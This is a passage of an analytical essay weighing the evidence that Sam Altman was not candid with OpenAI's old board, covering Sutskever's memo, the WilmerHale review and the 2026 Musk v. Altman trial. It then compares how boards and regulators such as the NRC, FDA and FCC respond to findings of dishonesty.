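Her evidence covers some of the five parts of a deception better than others. She can say what Altman told her and that Kwon told her something else, but Kwon is the best source for what he had actually advised. Altman's statement was clearly material, since it determined whether a model would get a safety review. But she checked it and did not act on it, so if it was a lie, it seems to have failed, at least by the time it mattered. She can't say what was in Altman's mind, and her "no" is an opinion on that point. To judge it, investigators would need to know what Kwon had told Altman before Altman spoke to her.

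Several honest explanations are possible, and each would have left a different trace.

| Honest explanation | Record that would support it |
|---|---|
| Kwon said no law required the review, and Altman took this as clearance | Kwon's message or note of the advice |
| Another company lawyer had cleared the model | A message from that lawyer |
| Kwon changed his mind before Murati asked him | Messages from Kwon on both dates |
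| Murati compressed or misremembered what Altman said | Altman's own written words, if there are any |

Altman could plausibly have meant another lawyer. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure Kwon had been general counsel at the time, and Sutskever couldn't remember. If Altman wrote "legal says it's fine" and someone else ran the legal department, the memo's heading would name the wrong person. If he named Kwon, this explanation fails. A single message would settle the matter, and one probably exists, because people at OpenAI evidently discussed such things in writing.

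If all four explanations failed, the episode would be serious. But it would still be a false statement to a colleague, and the board's public complaint was about candour towards the board.

**The Y Combinator departure.** Altman ran Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, until 2019. Sutskever wrote in the memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out "for similar behaviors", namely creating chaos, starting many new projects and setting people against each other. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap.

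Other accounts conflict. A few days after the dismissal, the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed people, that Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham had made Altman leave the firm. Graham wrote in May 2024 that nobody had fired Altman. He said Y Combinator had told Altman that if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, it should find someone else to run the firm, and Altman agreed. Graham had firsthand knowledge, which nobody in the memo's chain is known to have had, but he is also an old friend and mentor of Altman's.

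Who is right hardly matters here, because even Sutskever's version describes poor management and contains no false statement by anybody. The story serves only to suggest that Altman behaved the same way twice, which makes the rest of the memo easier to believe. That is propensity reasoning based on third-hand hearsay, and the directors should have disregarded the story or called Lightcap.

**The assurances to Sutskever and Pachocki.** This accusation is better supported, because Sutskever took part in the events. Jakub Pachocki was a senior researcher who later succeeded him as chief scientist. The memo describes an episode that involved "Sam lying", undermining Murati and Sutskever, and setting Pachocki against Sutskever. When Eddy asked what the lie was, Sutskever said Altman had been telling him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run".

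Sutskever knows firsthand what Altman told him, but not what Altman told Pachocki unless he was there or saw it in writing. So proving this item requires Pachocki's account or messages, and the exact words Altman used with each of them, with dates.

The dates of Altman's statements matter most. If he told Pachocki in June that he would lead a project, and told Sutskever in September that Sutskever would, he may simply have changed his mind, and the complaint is that he left Pachocki uninformed. If he said both things in the same week, a change of mind is hard to believe. Then either he had decided and misled one of them, or he had not decided and let each think he had. English judges have held since *Edgington* that misstating one's present intention can be fraud, so being undecided wouldn't make him innocent if his words were firm enough.

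But the words may not have been firm. A manager caught between two rivals often says something like "I want you to have a big role in this", and each rival hears a promise. Sutskever was one of the rivals, so he wasn't a neutral judge of what he had been promised. Eddy asked him whether he had perceived the conflict as lying, which was probably the most useful question anybody asked about this item. Sutskever's lawyer objected that the questioning was close to harassment, and the examination moved on.

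**Toner's seat on the board.** In October 2023 Toner co-wrote an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he found it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He discussed with Altman asking her to leave the board, and supported the idea at least at one point.

That December, The New York Times, citing people with knowledge of the conversations, reported that Altman had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner removed. When directors asked McCauley whether this was true, she called it "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokeswoman said the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection.

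On paper this is the strongest of the four. Altman allegedly made the statement to directors about a vote on the board's membership. The directors who took his calls know firsthand what he said, and McCauley knows what she had said to him, so no screenshot from Murati is needed. The most likely innocent explanation is that McCauley had complained about the article and Altman took her annoyance for a wish to remove its author. A call log and an early message from any of the directors ("Sam says Tasha thinks Helen should go, is that right?") would help a lot to prove or exclude it. Sutskever, the only director who has described such a conversation with Altman under oath, couldn't remember the specifics.

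### The WilmerHale review

Unlike the old board, the new board hired outside investigators. A special committee of Taylor and Summers retained the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Sutskever testified that the firm interviewed him and that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. He felt too far removed to judge the quality of the inquiry.

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review in March 2024. The firm had examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board and with executives. It found that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down. It concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning the people most affected, without a full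 inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever also called the process "rushed", and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

The committee then expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board. Taylor said the conclusion that they were the right leaders was unanimous. D'Angelo, who had probably asked for the memo and had voted to dismiss Altman, was on that board.

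People on both sides have read more into the summary than it contains. Altman's critics can cite the finding that the board's public statement, with its phrase about candour, "accurately recounted" the board's decision and reasons, but this means only that the directors gave their real reasons, not that the reasons were true. His defenders can cite the finding that the board was not obliged to remove him, but this leaves open whether he misled anyone. A board can dismiss a chief executive because it has lost confidence in him, so hardly any conduct would strictly oblige it to do so.

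Another finding has a similar gap. WilmerHale concluded that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about the safety and security of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. That list omits statements to the board, which were what the board had complained about. The finding also does not contradict the safety-board item, because Sutskever had used it as an example of lying, not as a warning about GPT-4 Turbo.

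OpenAI did not publish a finding on any individual accusation, name any interviewees, or state a standard of proof. The summary mentions several briefings to the committee but no written report. It also doesn't say how many documents the 30,000 were drawn from, so outsiders can't estimate what the search missed. Altman was running the company again during the inquiry, which can't have made it easier for employees to speak against him. These gaps don't show that WilmerHale got anything wrong, but they leave outsiders with little to go on except the committee's confidence.

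Toner and McCauley made much the same complaint in The Economist in May 2024, writing that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify the conclusion and had not released the report to employees, the press or the public. They stood by the dismissal and said senior leaders had privately told the board of serious concerns, including that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying".

Toner gave examples in a podcast interview that month. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, the company's investment fund. These accusations of omission would be fairly easy to test, because a board's emails and minutes should show what it had been told and when. There are possible answers to both. OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people there expected much of it. The company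 has said that Altman's ownership of the fund was a temporary arrangement that gave him no financial interest. Taylor replied that he was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues, and cited the WilmerHale review.

Events partly bore out Sutskever's reason for keeping Altman in the dark. Within a week of the dismissal, Altman had his job back and most of his opponents had lost their seats. But the directors could have had an administrator copy the relevant accounts on a Thursday night, put the accusations to Altman on the Friday, and spoken to Kwon, Lightcap and Pachocki over the weekend. Altman could still have rallied the staff and investors, but the directors would have had more than borrowed screenshots to show them.

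### What the judge let jurors hear

Musk's lawyers wanted to use the dismissal as evidence that Altman deceives people, and OpenAI's lawyers wanted to use the WilmerHale review as evidence that he had been cleared. On 25 March, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California restricted both in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026).

| Material | Who objected | Ruling |
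|---|---|---|
| WilmerHale's review and findings, with the press release and board resolutions | Musk | Excluded, though witnesses could say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers |
| A Wall Street Journal article of March 2025 on the dismissal, and testimony quoting it | OpenAI | Excluded as hearsay |
| Toner's testimony about the Economist article | OpenAI | Allowed |
| A former executive's social media posts on why he left OpenAI | OpenAI | Excluded as hearsay with no relevant other use |

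Musk had argued that the WilmerHale findings were hearsay and unfairly prejudicial, and that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. Gonzalez Rogers did not want the jury to hear that a prominent firm had investigated independently and that OpenAI had relied on it. To weigh that, jurors would have needed to know how good the investigation was, and she was not willing to hold "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". Her ruling also excluded a finding that could have helped Musk, that the old board had stated its reasons accurately.

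Musk's lawyers had said they would offer only depositions in which witnesses answered questions about the two articles, not the articles themselves. This failed for the Journal article. No witness had written it, and McCauley reading it aloud in a deposition did not make its words her own evidence. The judge called this a "backdoor". But Toner and McCauley had written the Economist article, so lawyers could ask Toner about its statements as they could about anything else she had said.

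The former executive's posts dated from May 2024. Musk's lawyers offered them to show that Musk had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn before then, not to prove that what the posts said was true. The judge pointed out that Musk had already said he reached that conclusion, and hired lawyers to look into it, in 2023.

She applied the same approach to the decisions of the California and Delaware attorneys general not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI witnesses could mention the negotiations but not the outcome, because nobody from either office would testify. Her test throughout the order was whether the jury would see someone who could answer questions about the document. She allowed two exceptions. If one side raised an excluded subject, the other could ask her to reconsider, and either side could use excluded material to challenge a witness's credibility after discussing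 it with her.

The order did not address Sutskever's memo. The jury heard about the memo from Sutskever himself and heard the safety-board story from its source, which avoided most of the hearsay problems the memo alone would have raised.

### The testimony of May 2026

The trial began in Oakland in late April. Before Altman testified, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that two weeks of evidence had produced no smoking-gun document. Gonzalez Rogers told the court that the trial, like many, "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

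Toner testified by video that the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" to mean there was "no one single cause". *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight, and that a starting point was Sutskever confiding his concerns to her. McCauley also testified about the decision.

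Asked whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest with her, Murati said, "Not always." She agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another.

Sutskever appeared in person on 11 May. He confirmed the accusation on the first page of the memo and said that he had discussed Altman's removal with Murati "for a long time". He said he had signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. That reason is believable, so his signature is poor evidence that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

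Altman testified the next day. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began cross-examination by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman answered, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that. He disagreed with the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

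The question produced almost no evidence, because an honest chief executive and a dishonest one would both say yes, giving the answer a likelihood ratio of about 1. Asking Altman what Kwon had told him about GPT-4 Turbo, and on what day, would have been less dramatic but could have produced a checkable answer.

Taylor, by then chairman for over two years, defended him. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee* reports his testimony that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his ties to other companies. Musk's lawyers had emphasised OpenAI's dealings with Stripe, Cerebras and Helion, companies in which Altman has a stake, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes. A conflict of interest that a chief executive declares isn't a deception, so Taylor's evidence answers part of the accusation, and a fair dossier would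 include it. But he was not on the board in 2023 and can't say what Altman told the directors then. He was also describing disclosures that Altman made after a dismissal over candour, to a board that had just tightened its conflict-of-interest policy.

Every one of these witnesses had something at stake.

| Witness | Interest | Likely effect on the testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Murati | Runs Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company; was the memo's main source | Towards criticism of Altman |
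| Sutskever | OpenAI stake worth about $7 billion; thinks OpenAI is probably paying his legal fees | Towards protecting OpenAI |
| Sutskever | Founded a rival company; had wanted Altman out for a year | Towards criticism of Altman |
| Toner and McCauley | Made the decision and lost their seats over it | Towards justifying the dismissal |
| Taylor | Chairs the board that kept Altman on | Towards justifying his return |
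| Altman | Defendant; Musk wanted the court to remove him | Towards denial |

Sutskever had a stake in OpenAI worth billions of dollars, and its chief executive's reputation presumably affects the company's value. Criticising Altman in open court therefore went against his financial interest, and testimony of that kind usually deserves a little extra weight. It shows that he was sincere, but not that he was right about events he had learned of from Murati.

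Murati's earlier statements also belong beside her testimony. In March 2024, while still at OpenAI, she wrote that she and Altman had "a strong and productive relationship", that she had given the directors her views only when they asked, and that Altman already knew those views. An opponent could call this inconsistent with her 2026 testimony. The testimony is probably franker, because employees have good reason to be diplomatic about their chief executive in public. The two accounts could also both be true, since a person can have a productive relationship with a boss who is "not always" candid.

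OpenAI's side was also suspicious of the directors. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the dismissal the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He opposed it and recalled the other directors as more supportive, Toner most of all, but he did not remember whether any of them had argued for it. The talks ended very quickly. They are weak evidence of why the directors voted as they did, because they took place after the vote. By then the board had reason to consider unusual proposals, since it had just lost its chief executive and faced losing its staff.

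### A verdict about dates

Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own and dismissed his claims.

The jury did not decide whether Altman had deceived anybody. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, the verdict form shows answers only to the questions about time limits. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk had happened before those dates. The latest of them is fifteen months before Altman's dismissal, so most of what the jury had heard about his candour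 in 2023 had little to do with the question it answered.

The judge said afterwards that there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding". Anyone quoting that sentence should say that the finding was that Musk had sued too late. It neither vindicates Altman nor shows that Musk would have won if he had sued in time.

Musk said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his post, which said, "The only question is WHEN they did it!" The appeal would have to begin with the time limits. If he won, the most likely result would be another trial about whether OpenAI broke its promises to him, in which Altman's dealings with Murati and the old board would again be side evidence.

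### What the public record establishes

| Matter | Established | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The dismissal | The directors had lost trust in Altman and acted without hearing his side | Whether he had misled them |
| The safety board | Murati swears that Altman's account of the legal advice did not match Kwon's | What Kwon had told Altman, and so whether Altman knew he was wrong |
| Y Combinator | Sutskever repeated a third-hand story that he had not checked; Graham denies that anyone fired Altman | Why Altman left, which has little bearing on his honesty at OpenAI |
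| Sutskever and Pachocki | Sutskever swears that Altman told the two of them conflicting things | The words, the dates and Pachocki's account |
| Toner's seat | Altman and Sutskever discussed asking her to leave | Whether Altman misreported McCauley's view, which he disputes |
| ChatGPT and the Startup Fund | Toner says that Altman kept the directors uninformed | What the board's own emails and minutes show |
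| The WilmerHale review | The firm found the dismissal lawful but not required | What it concluded about each accusation |
| The verdict | Musk sued too late | Every question about honesty |

The accusation on the memo's first page, of a consistent pattern, is harder to place in a table. Murati, Sutskever and Toner each worked with Altman directly and have testified to doubts about his candour, so it is well established that senior people around him distrusted him. Their reasons are less independent than their number suggests, because Murati supplied Sutskever with material, and Sutskever's approach to Toner helped to start the directors' discussions. The two accusations that depend least on Murati concern Toner's seat and what the directors weren't told. The board's own records would be decisive on both.

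## What boards and safety regulators do with a finding of dishonesty

Sam Altman's board went straight from losing trust in him to dismissing him. Boards can also take milder measures and a few harsher ones, and the evidence they need varies widely between measures. Regulators of nuclear plants, drug makers and broadcasters face the same choice about whole organisations, because they also rely on what the people they supervise tell them.

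### A board's options

Suppose the inquiry into the invented audit has found that the chief executive knew from 9 March that nobody would audit the product, and that she told no director before the launch on 1 April.

| Measure | What the directors need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closer supervision | A reasonable doubt about her reports on some subject | She may still control much of what they see |
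| Separating roles | A reason not to let one person both run an activity and report on it | Protects only the activity they separate |
| Dismissal without cause | Good faith and a sensible process | The company usually owes severance |
| Dismissal for cause | Evidence that meets the contract's definition, perhaps in front of a judge | Expensive if it fails |
| Recovery of pay | Restated accounts, a contract term that allows it, or proof of fraud or breach of duty | Often takes a lawsuit |
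| Referral to authorities | Documents that suggest an offence | The board loses control of the timing and the scope |

Closer supervision takes little effort and also produces evidence. The directors could have the head of security report to them every month and ask the auditors to copy a director on their letters. They could then compare the bad news they receive directly with what the executive tells them. After a year, they would know how often she had reported such news and how often she hadn't, a count most dossiers leave out.

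A board can separate an executive's roles without accusing her of anything. If she also chairs the board, the directors can appoint an independent chair, as many companies routinely do. They can also move the security team out of her line of command, so that nobody who wants an early launch decides what the board hears about security.

Directors who have grounds to dismiss an executive for cause don't have to use them. McDonald's shareholders sued the company's directors, partly for treating Steve Easterbrook's departure as "without cause". Sherry (2023) reports that Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because the complaint did not support an inference that this choice breached the directors' duties.

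Since late 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover bonuses that executives would not have earned under corrected accounts, whether or not the executives were honest. A missing security audit would not trigger this rule. To recover pay in that case, the board would need a clause in the executive's contract or would have to sue, as McDonald's did before it recovered Easterbrook's severance.

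American companies generally have no duty to report an executive's crime to prosecutors, but regulated businesses often have to inform their regulator. A British bank, for example, must tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to know. If the board makes a referral, it should send the documents, including those that help the executive, and use neutral language.

### An officer's duty to inform the board

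Her silence from 9 March could be a breach of duty even if she never said anything false. Laster reasoned in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2023), an earlier ruling in the shareholders' suit, that directors can get relevant and timely information only if the officers who run the company report it to them. Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non-Director Corporate Officers* notes that Delaware courts had until then expressly recognised oversight duties only for directors. An officer's duty covers their own area of responsibility, which for a chief executive is the whole company.

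The leading case on what a chief executive must tell the board is *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (2020). John Haley, chairman and chief executive of the consulting company Towers Watson, negotiated its merger with the insurance broker Willis. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Disclosure Regarding Director's Conflict During Merger Negotiations* (2020) explains that his directors knew he would run the combined company and would probably earn much more there. Shareholders alleged that the directors didn't know about a specific pay proposal. According to Potter Anderson's *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*, a large Willis shareholder had shown Haley a plan that could increase his pay fivefold, and he did not mention it to the directors while he was renegotiating the merger terms.

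The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' suit proceed by four votes to one. The majority thought the pay proposal would have been material to the Towers board. Sherry (2020), in *CEO sold out shareholders for higher post-merger comp, plaintiffs alleged*, reports that the dissenting justice thought the directors already expected the CEO to get a raise and that the details added nothing important. The majority has the better argument, since directors who knew how much he might gain could have watched the negotiations more closely or sent somebody else. However, the court assumed the allegations were true, and the parties settled before trial.

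Morris James, a Delaware law firm, notes that courts have said much less about what matters to fellow directors than about what matters to shareholders. Still, *Haley* answers one defence the invented chief executive might raise, that the directors already knew she wanted to spend less on audits. Even if that is true, they did not know from this that she had cancelled this one, and they could have delayed the launch if she had told them.

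### Acting early or finding out first

A board with incomplete evidence can act now or keep investigating. Waiting leaves the directors relying on reports they doubt, and gives a dishonest executive time to delete records and gather supporters. But further inquiry may turn up an email that clears the executive, and staff and investors are more likely to accept a decision that the board can explain. OpenAI's board acted without a full inquiry and reversed its decision within days.

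An example with invented figures shows when it is worth waiting for an inquiry before dismissing a chief executive. Suppose that wrongly dismissing an honest chief executive would cost the company $10 million, that a dishonest one does $5 million of damage a month, and that the directors put the chance of dishonesty at 30%. Dismissing her today has an expected cost of $7 million (a 70% chance of losing $10 million). An inquiry that reliably finds the truth in two months has an expected cost of $3 million (a 30% chance of $10 million of damage while it runs), plus fees. The inquiry remains the better choice unless it takes more than about four and a half months.

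If the chance of dishonesty is 80%, dismissing the executive today costs $2 million on average, and the two-month inquiry costs $8 million. Real inquiries also miss things, so these figures understate the cost of an inquiry.

Suspending a chief executive is often better than dismissing them immediately or leaving them in place during the inquiry. Suspension stops most of the damage while the inquiry runs, and the board can reverse it, although a chief executive who returns from a widely known suspension will have lost some authority. Market Basket's directors suspended Arthur Demoulas before they investigated him. Closer supervision can serve the same purpose if the board's doubts concern only one subject.

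### Nuclear plants and Three Mile Island

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's reactors but can inspect only a small part of what happens in them. Its regulation *Completeness and accuracy of information* (section 50.9) therefore requires everything a licence holder or applicant tells the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". One false report is enough for a violation, even if it was unintentional. If a plant's operator identifies information with significant implications for public safety, it must notify the NRC within two working days. An operator that never recognised the significance hasn't broken this part of the rule, which protects people who make honest mistakes but also, to some extent, people who avoid looking.

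The NRC's companion rule, *Deliberate misconduct* (1998, section 50.5), applies to individuals. An employee or contractor breaks it by submitting information that they know to be materially incomplete or inaccurate, or by intentionally causing the plant to violate its obligations. The NRC can then act against that person as well as the company, for example by barring them from licensed work for several years. Both rules rest on the Atomic Energy Act, which the NRC has noted allows the agency to revoke a licence over a single material false statement.

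The NRC adopted both rules after a long dispute about whether it could trust the owners of Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. When Unit 2 partially melted down in March 1979, the undamaged Unit 1 was closed for refuelling. The NRC ordered Unit 1 to stay shut until the operator, Metropolitan Edison, showed that it could run the reactor safely. During the hearings, evidence kept emerging that people at the company had misled the regulator.

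In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order, CLI-85-09* (1985), the commissioners defined integrity as enough character to run the plant safely and within the rules. They looked at candour, truthfulness, willingness to obey requirements and acceptance of responsibility, but only in conduct connected with running a reactor safely. They said they should generally judge acts bearing on integrity as a pattern, including what the company had done to correct them. The table shows how they dealt with the main incidents.

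| Incident | Why the commissioners thought it no longer barred a restart |
|---|---|
| Staff falsified leak tests at Unit 2 before the accident | Nearly all the operators involved had gone from Unit 1, and investigators had cleared the one who remained |
| Operators cheated in licensing exams | The company had rebuilt its training, and its current managers had not condoned the cheating |
| The company gave inaccurate answers to a formal notice of violation | It had removed the people mainly responsible |
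| Managers retaliated against Richard Parks, an engineer who raised safety concerns about the clean-up | It was a single act, and the main official involved had left the site |
| Herman Dieckamp, president of the parent company, sent a congressman a disputed account of the accident | He no longer had day-to-day responsibility for the plant |

Each of these answers is reasonable on its own, but the explanation that the old management was at fault and had left does not fit all of them as well. Metropolitan Edison had handed the plant to a sister company, GPU Nuclear, in 1982, and the commissioners accepted that GPU Nuclear was responsible for the treatment of Parks.

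Commissioner James Asselstine made a similar objection in his dissent. He wrote that his colleagues acknowledged that a pattern would matter but considered each transgression separately and settled for "shuffling around individuals". In his view, the company had usually admitted its failings only when denying them threatened to delay the restart. The NRC's staff had concluded in 1984 that they would probably have found the company unacceptable if they had known of the pattern earlier, but they accepted it that year because of its new managers and its later record.

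According to the Third Circuit's *In re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc.* (1985), eight of GPU Nuclear's twelve senior officers had joined after the accident. Three outside directors formed a safety committee with its own staff and budget. The NRC barred most of Unit 2's former operators and several of its managers from responsible posts at Unit 1 unless the agency approved. The company had met 155 conditions by the time the commissioners voted to allow the restart in May 1985. They voted four to one, the Christian Science Monitor reported, although Pennsylvania's governor and both its senators had asked for a delay.

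In January 1984 the NRC also said that the company could temporarily move some employees out of nuclear work while investigations of unresolved accusations continued, much as a board might suspend a chief executive. Whether Dieckamp had been honest was still undecided when the commissioners voted.

The appeals court upheld the restart, but it asked only whether the decision was arbitrary or unlawful. Unit 1 ran until 2019 without a comparable accident. That record is consistent with the majority's judgement, but it is weak evidence that the company had become more honest, since most reactors run for decades without a meltdown.

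*Three Mile Island Falsified Reactor Coolant Leak Rates*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, criticizes the NRC's investigations for finding no evidence of criminal conduct in the leak tests. Prosecutors later brought eleven charges against Metropolitan Edison, which pleaded guilty to one and no contest to six.

### Drug applications and Ranbaxy

In 1988 a congressional subcommittee began investigating generic drug makers. Investigators eventually found that four employees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, had taken illegal payments and that at least eleven companies had submitted false data. The FDA responded in 1991 with *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities*, now known as the Application Integrity Policy.

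The FDA's policy applies when a "pattern or practice" of wrongful conduct raises a significant question about the reliability of a company's data. The FDA did not set a minimum number of incidents. Some companies wanted it to prove intent first, but it refused, because carelessness can also make data unreliable and a pattern of errors may be enough to cast doubt on everything else a company submits. This standard is sensible for deciding whether to rely on data, but because it does not require intent, it would be a poor basis for concluding that anyone lied.

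Companies also objected that the FDA could suspend work on applications in which it had found nothing wrong. The FDA replied that every company it had caught paying FDA employees turned out to have submitted false data, and that in most cases where it found fraud or discrepancies in one application, it found them in others. These companies had already attracted an investigation, so the figures don't measure how common fraud was in the industry, but they do support checking a company's other applications after finding a false one.

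Once the policy applies, the FDA normally stops its scientific review of the affected applications until it has checked whether the data are valid. It doesn't have to hold a hearing first. If it finds fraud in an application, it ordinarily refuses or withdraws approval, and the company has to submit a new application that its most senior official certifies as accurate.

To regain the FDA's trust, a company has to cooperate with investigators and remove everyone who may have been involved from authority over matters the agency regulates, though it need not dismiss them. It should also hire outside consultants to look for further wrongdoing, and they must send their reports to the FDA and the company at the same time so that the company can't edit them first. The chief executive then signs a plan of corrections, and the FDA inspects again to check that the company has carried it out. The FDA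 doesn't rely on the consultants' findings alone. One commenter had told it of a consultant who missed false statements.

In February 2009 the FDA applied the policy to Ranbaxy, an Indian company that was then one of the world's largest makers of generic drugs. The action covered applications that relied on data from the company's factory at Paonta Sahib. Dinesh Thakur, a former manager, had contacted the FDA in 2005 with evidence that the company had invented test data. Under a 2012 court settlement, Ranbaxy agreed to hire outside experts to audit its applications, withdraw those containing false data and set up an office to check data reliability. In 2013 its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges over adulterated drugs, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in fines and civil settlements.

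The case shows two limits of the policy. About three and a half years passed between Thakur's warning and the FDA's decision, and the company's drugs stayed on sale for much of that time. The finding also applied to a factory, not the whole company. In November 2011, while the restrictions on Paonta Sahib were still in force, the FDA approved Ranbaxy's generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, to be made at a plant in New Jersey. That made sense if the problem was one factory's data, but much less sense if it was the managers' honesty.

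The industry lawyer Gibbs (2005) complained that a powerful and little-known policy, written because of generic drug makers, was now being used against medical device companies. The policy also did not end the problem it was meant to address. According to Citeline's *Top FDA Compliance Official Notes 'Revival' Of Data Integrity Fraud*, an FDA official warned generic drug makers that data integrity fraud was returning as companies raced to copy brand-name drugs whose patents were expiring.

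### Broadcasting and RKO General

RKO General, a subsidiary of the tyre maker General Tire, owned television and radio stations, which need licences from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In December 1975 a rival for RKO General's Boston television licence told the FCC that General Tire had bribed officials and kept secret accounts.

In January 1976, RKO told the FCC that there was "no factual or legal foundation" for the charges, although the SEC was already asking General Tire about its overseas payments. RKO did not report the SEC's formal investigation when it began in February, and waited until May to pass on preliminary findings that General Tire had given its own shareholders three months earlier. In July 1977, General Tire published a report, required by its settlement with the SEC, that admitted extensive misconduct.

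In 1980 the FCC refused, on several grounds, to renew RKO's television licences in Boston, New York and Los Angeles. In *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981), the D.C. Circuit rejected most of these grounds. The FCC had condemned RKO's trading practices of the early 1960s by a standard it set later. It had also found, without giving RKO a hearing, that the company knowingly filed false financial reports, although the reports might have been careless. The judges had earlier warned the FCC against reacting to an "overall" situation without explaining how much each violation counted, and the same warning applies to anyone assessing a dossier.

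The judges upheld the loss of RKO's Boston licence because the company had not been candid. Its lawyers said its statements were technically correct, but the judges faulted RKO for what it had left out. Unlike an ordinary defendant in a lawsuit, an applicant for a licence has to volunteer the important facts. The judges quoted a 1946 Supreme Court decision: "The fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed." RKO could therefore lose its licence for attempting to deceive the FCC, even if the attempt failed.

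The FCC could not rely on what the licence holder told it, whether RKO's managers had hidden the facts or General Tire had hidden them from the managers, so the court didn't need to know which had happened. This reasoning suits a permission that a regulator grants to an organisation, but it could not support a finding that any particular manager lied.

Normally the FCC would have had to hold a hearing on candour. The judges excused the lack of one because RKO itself had filed the documents containing the evidence, knew what the issue was, and had been able to respond. They sent the New York and Los Angeles cases back because the concealment had happened in the Boston proceeding. They also criticised everyone involved for a dispute that had lasted over fifteen years. In 1987 an FCC judge found RKO unfit to hold its remaining licences, and the company sold its stations over the next few years.

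The FCC still treats honesty with the agency as an issue in every case. The D.C. Circuit (1993) upheld the FCC's disqualification of an applicant for lack of candour even though the agency had never formally listed candour as an issue for the hearing. This practice makes lying to the FCC risky, but it also means an applicant may not realise that its honesty is in question until it has lost.

### Comparing the regimes

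| Regime | Trigger | Incidents needed | Who bears the finding | What can follow | How trust returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC accuracy rule | Materially inaccurate or incomplete information | One | Licence holder or applicant | Fines and orders; revocation in the worst cases | Corrections that inspectors can check |
| NRC misconduct rule | Knowingly false information or deliberate violation | One | Individual or company, including contractors | Fines, or a ban from licensed work | The ban ends or the NRC lifts it |
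| Three Mile Island review | Doubts about competence and integrity | A pattern, weighed with corrections | Operating company | Continued shutdown; removal of managers | New managers, outside directors and 155 conditions |
| FDA integrity policy | Conduct that makes data doubtful, with or without intent | Several; no fixed number | Company or one of its sites | Suspended reviews; withdrawn approvals | Outside audit, removal of those involved, signed plan, new inspection |
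| FCC candour rule | False statements or concealment in dealings with the FCC | One serious episode | Licence holder, even if its parent hid the facts | Refusal to renew | No set route; the company can argue for its other stations |

More incidents seem to be needed when the consequences extend beyond the incidents themselves. The NRC can penalise one false report because the penalty is for that report. The FDA needs a pattern because it stops reviewing applications that may be sound. A board can use the same distinction. One proven omission about an audit justifies checking everything the chief executive says about security, but doubting all her reports requires a broader record.

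A finding against an organisation also lets it recover by replacing people. This helps if those people caused the dishonesty, but a company may dismiss junior staff to protect its leaders. The British regulator's ban on Jes Staley avoids this problem because it applies to him at any bank, though it does not affect colleagues who accepted his account.

Regulators find it harder to refuse permission when the public needs what the dishonest company provides. The FDA's policy lets it keep reviewing important new treatments, such as drugs for AIDS, while it investigates their makers. When opponents asked the NRC to postpone the restart of Three Mile Island, one reason it gave for refusing was that each month of delay would cost the utility's customers $6.7 million. The NRC said, however, that economics played no part in its decision to allow the restart.

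## How much weight AI lab oversight should give such a dossier

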